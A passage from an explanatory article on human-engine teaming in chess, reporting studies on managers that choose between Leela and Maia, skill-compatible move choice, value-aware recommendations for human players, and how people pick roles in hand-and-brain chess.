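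The network received only the board, with no win probabilities or priors. Shoresh and Loewenstein argue that neural networks' confidence scores are poorly calibrated and hard to compare between different kinds of player. Their experiment shows that a program can learn when to switch between partners without any estimate of the engine's uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether such an estimate would help.

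The opponent was Stockfish 11, searching to depth 1:

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team managed by Stockfish 14 (best result) | 50.1% |
| Team managed by the trained network | 54.4% |
| Team managed by simulating the rest of the game | 79.9% |
| Stockfish 14 at depth 15, playing its own moves | 94.2% |

The trained network's team showed synergy, beating both of its members by a wide margin. But Stockfish 14 would have done far better by playing its own moves instead of the team's. The 79.9% figure also overstates what a practical manager could achieve, because the simulations used the actual opponent's program to predict the opponent's replies.

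Shoresh and Loewenstein then tried three stronger Leela networks against stronger opponents. With the first, the team still did better than Leela alone when either the trained network or Stockfish was the manager. With the other two, only the simulating manager improved on Leela. It used Maia's moves sparingly, so the gains probably came from a few important decisions that the other managers couldn't identify. A club player and a full-strength Stockfish differ more in strength than the partners in any of these teams.

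In the evenly matched team, the trained network tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the team was further ahead. The team led by an average of 5.5 points of material when the network chose Maia, compared with 1.0 when it chose Leela. No single feature explained much, however, and a simple weighted sum of such features chose the same partner every time. A rule like "ask the human in endgames" would probably work no better.

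Maia is a limited substitute for a person. It matches a little over half of human moves, and in the team it kept some human habits, such as a tendency to capture and give check. But it can't question the engine, try out a line on the board or learn its partner's weaknesses, as the freestyle players could. It also can't get tired or defer to the engine out of habit. A real person might therefore add either more or less to the team than Maia did.

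No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a current full-strength engine with and without a human adviser. Such a test would be slow to run from the normal starting position. If 98% of games were drawn and the team scored 50.5%, its lead would reach two standard errors only after about 800 games. Starting from positions that engines are known to misjudge would take fewer games, but would only show whether humans help in those positions.

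### When the human has to play on

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* measured how much it helps to choose moves that a weaker partner can follow up. Each team paired a strong program with a weak one, a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. In one format, a coin toss before every move decided which program played it, and neither could consult the other.

The most successful program in this format considered who might make each of the next two moves and chose the move with the best average outcome. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 points of win probability, compared with 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21.

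Part of this gain came from leading the other team's weak player into mistakes, which wouldn't work against an opponent that was always strong. The advantage was also smaller when the program worked with models of 23 particular players that it had not been designed for, with a median score of 53.3%. No human players took part in these tests.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end. For each position, their method recommends the move with the highest expected score if the player makes all the later moves. Suppose one move wins by force, but players rated 1200 score only 55% after it, while they score 70% after a simpler move. Stockfish would recommend the first move, but this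 method would recommend the second.

Twenty players rated from 800 to 2400 played 600 games in all. Each game began just after a move from Stockfish, the new method, or the human baseline. The participant then played at blitz speed against a program imitating players of about the same rating. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the new method's moves than after either alternative. At the lowest ratings, the lead over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest players did equally well after the new method's moves and Stockfish's.

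These gains are much larger than a player could expect in an ordinary game, because the researchers chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. In simulations from random positions, the advantage over Stockfish's move was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the program was choosing more than about 5% of a simulated 2400-rated player's moves, because the player was no longer making all the later moves.

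This is good evidence that a program should consider who will continue the game, but it isn't evidence for letting that person choose the move. The human baseline also did worse than the new method. If the only concern is that the player may not be able to follow up the engine's move, the program can recommend one that is easier to follow up.

### When the decision is the human's to make

People may want to make a decision themselves even when doing so would not improve it. Nargund and colleagues studied this with 21 players in a version of "hand and brain" chess, where one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. On each turn, the participant chose one role and Maia, set to a rating of 1500, took the other.

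Across more than 1,100 decisions, players mostly kept the role they had. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control, although Maia then made the move. In interviews, players said they chose roles based on how good they thought Maia was, which part of the task was harder, and how much they wanted to influence the game's direction. Their moves tended to be worse after they switched roles, but switching may not have caused the mistakes, since players may have switched when the position became difficult.

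The study shows that people care about which decisions they keep and may not want to hand the hard ones to a program. It wasn't designed to show who should decide, and win rates couldn't show that.

Suppose a player needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament. One move gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, and another draws for certain. An engine that maximizes expected score will choose the first, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the player has good reason to choose the second. A program could allow for this if the player told it what result they needed, but the player would still have to decide whether to take the risk.
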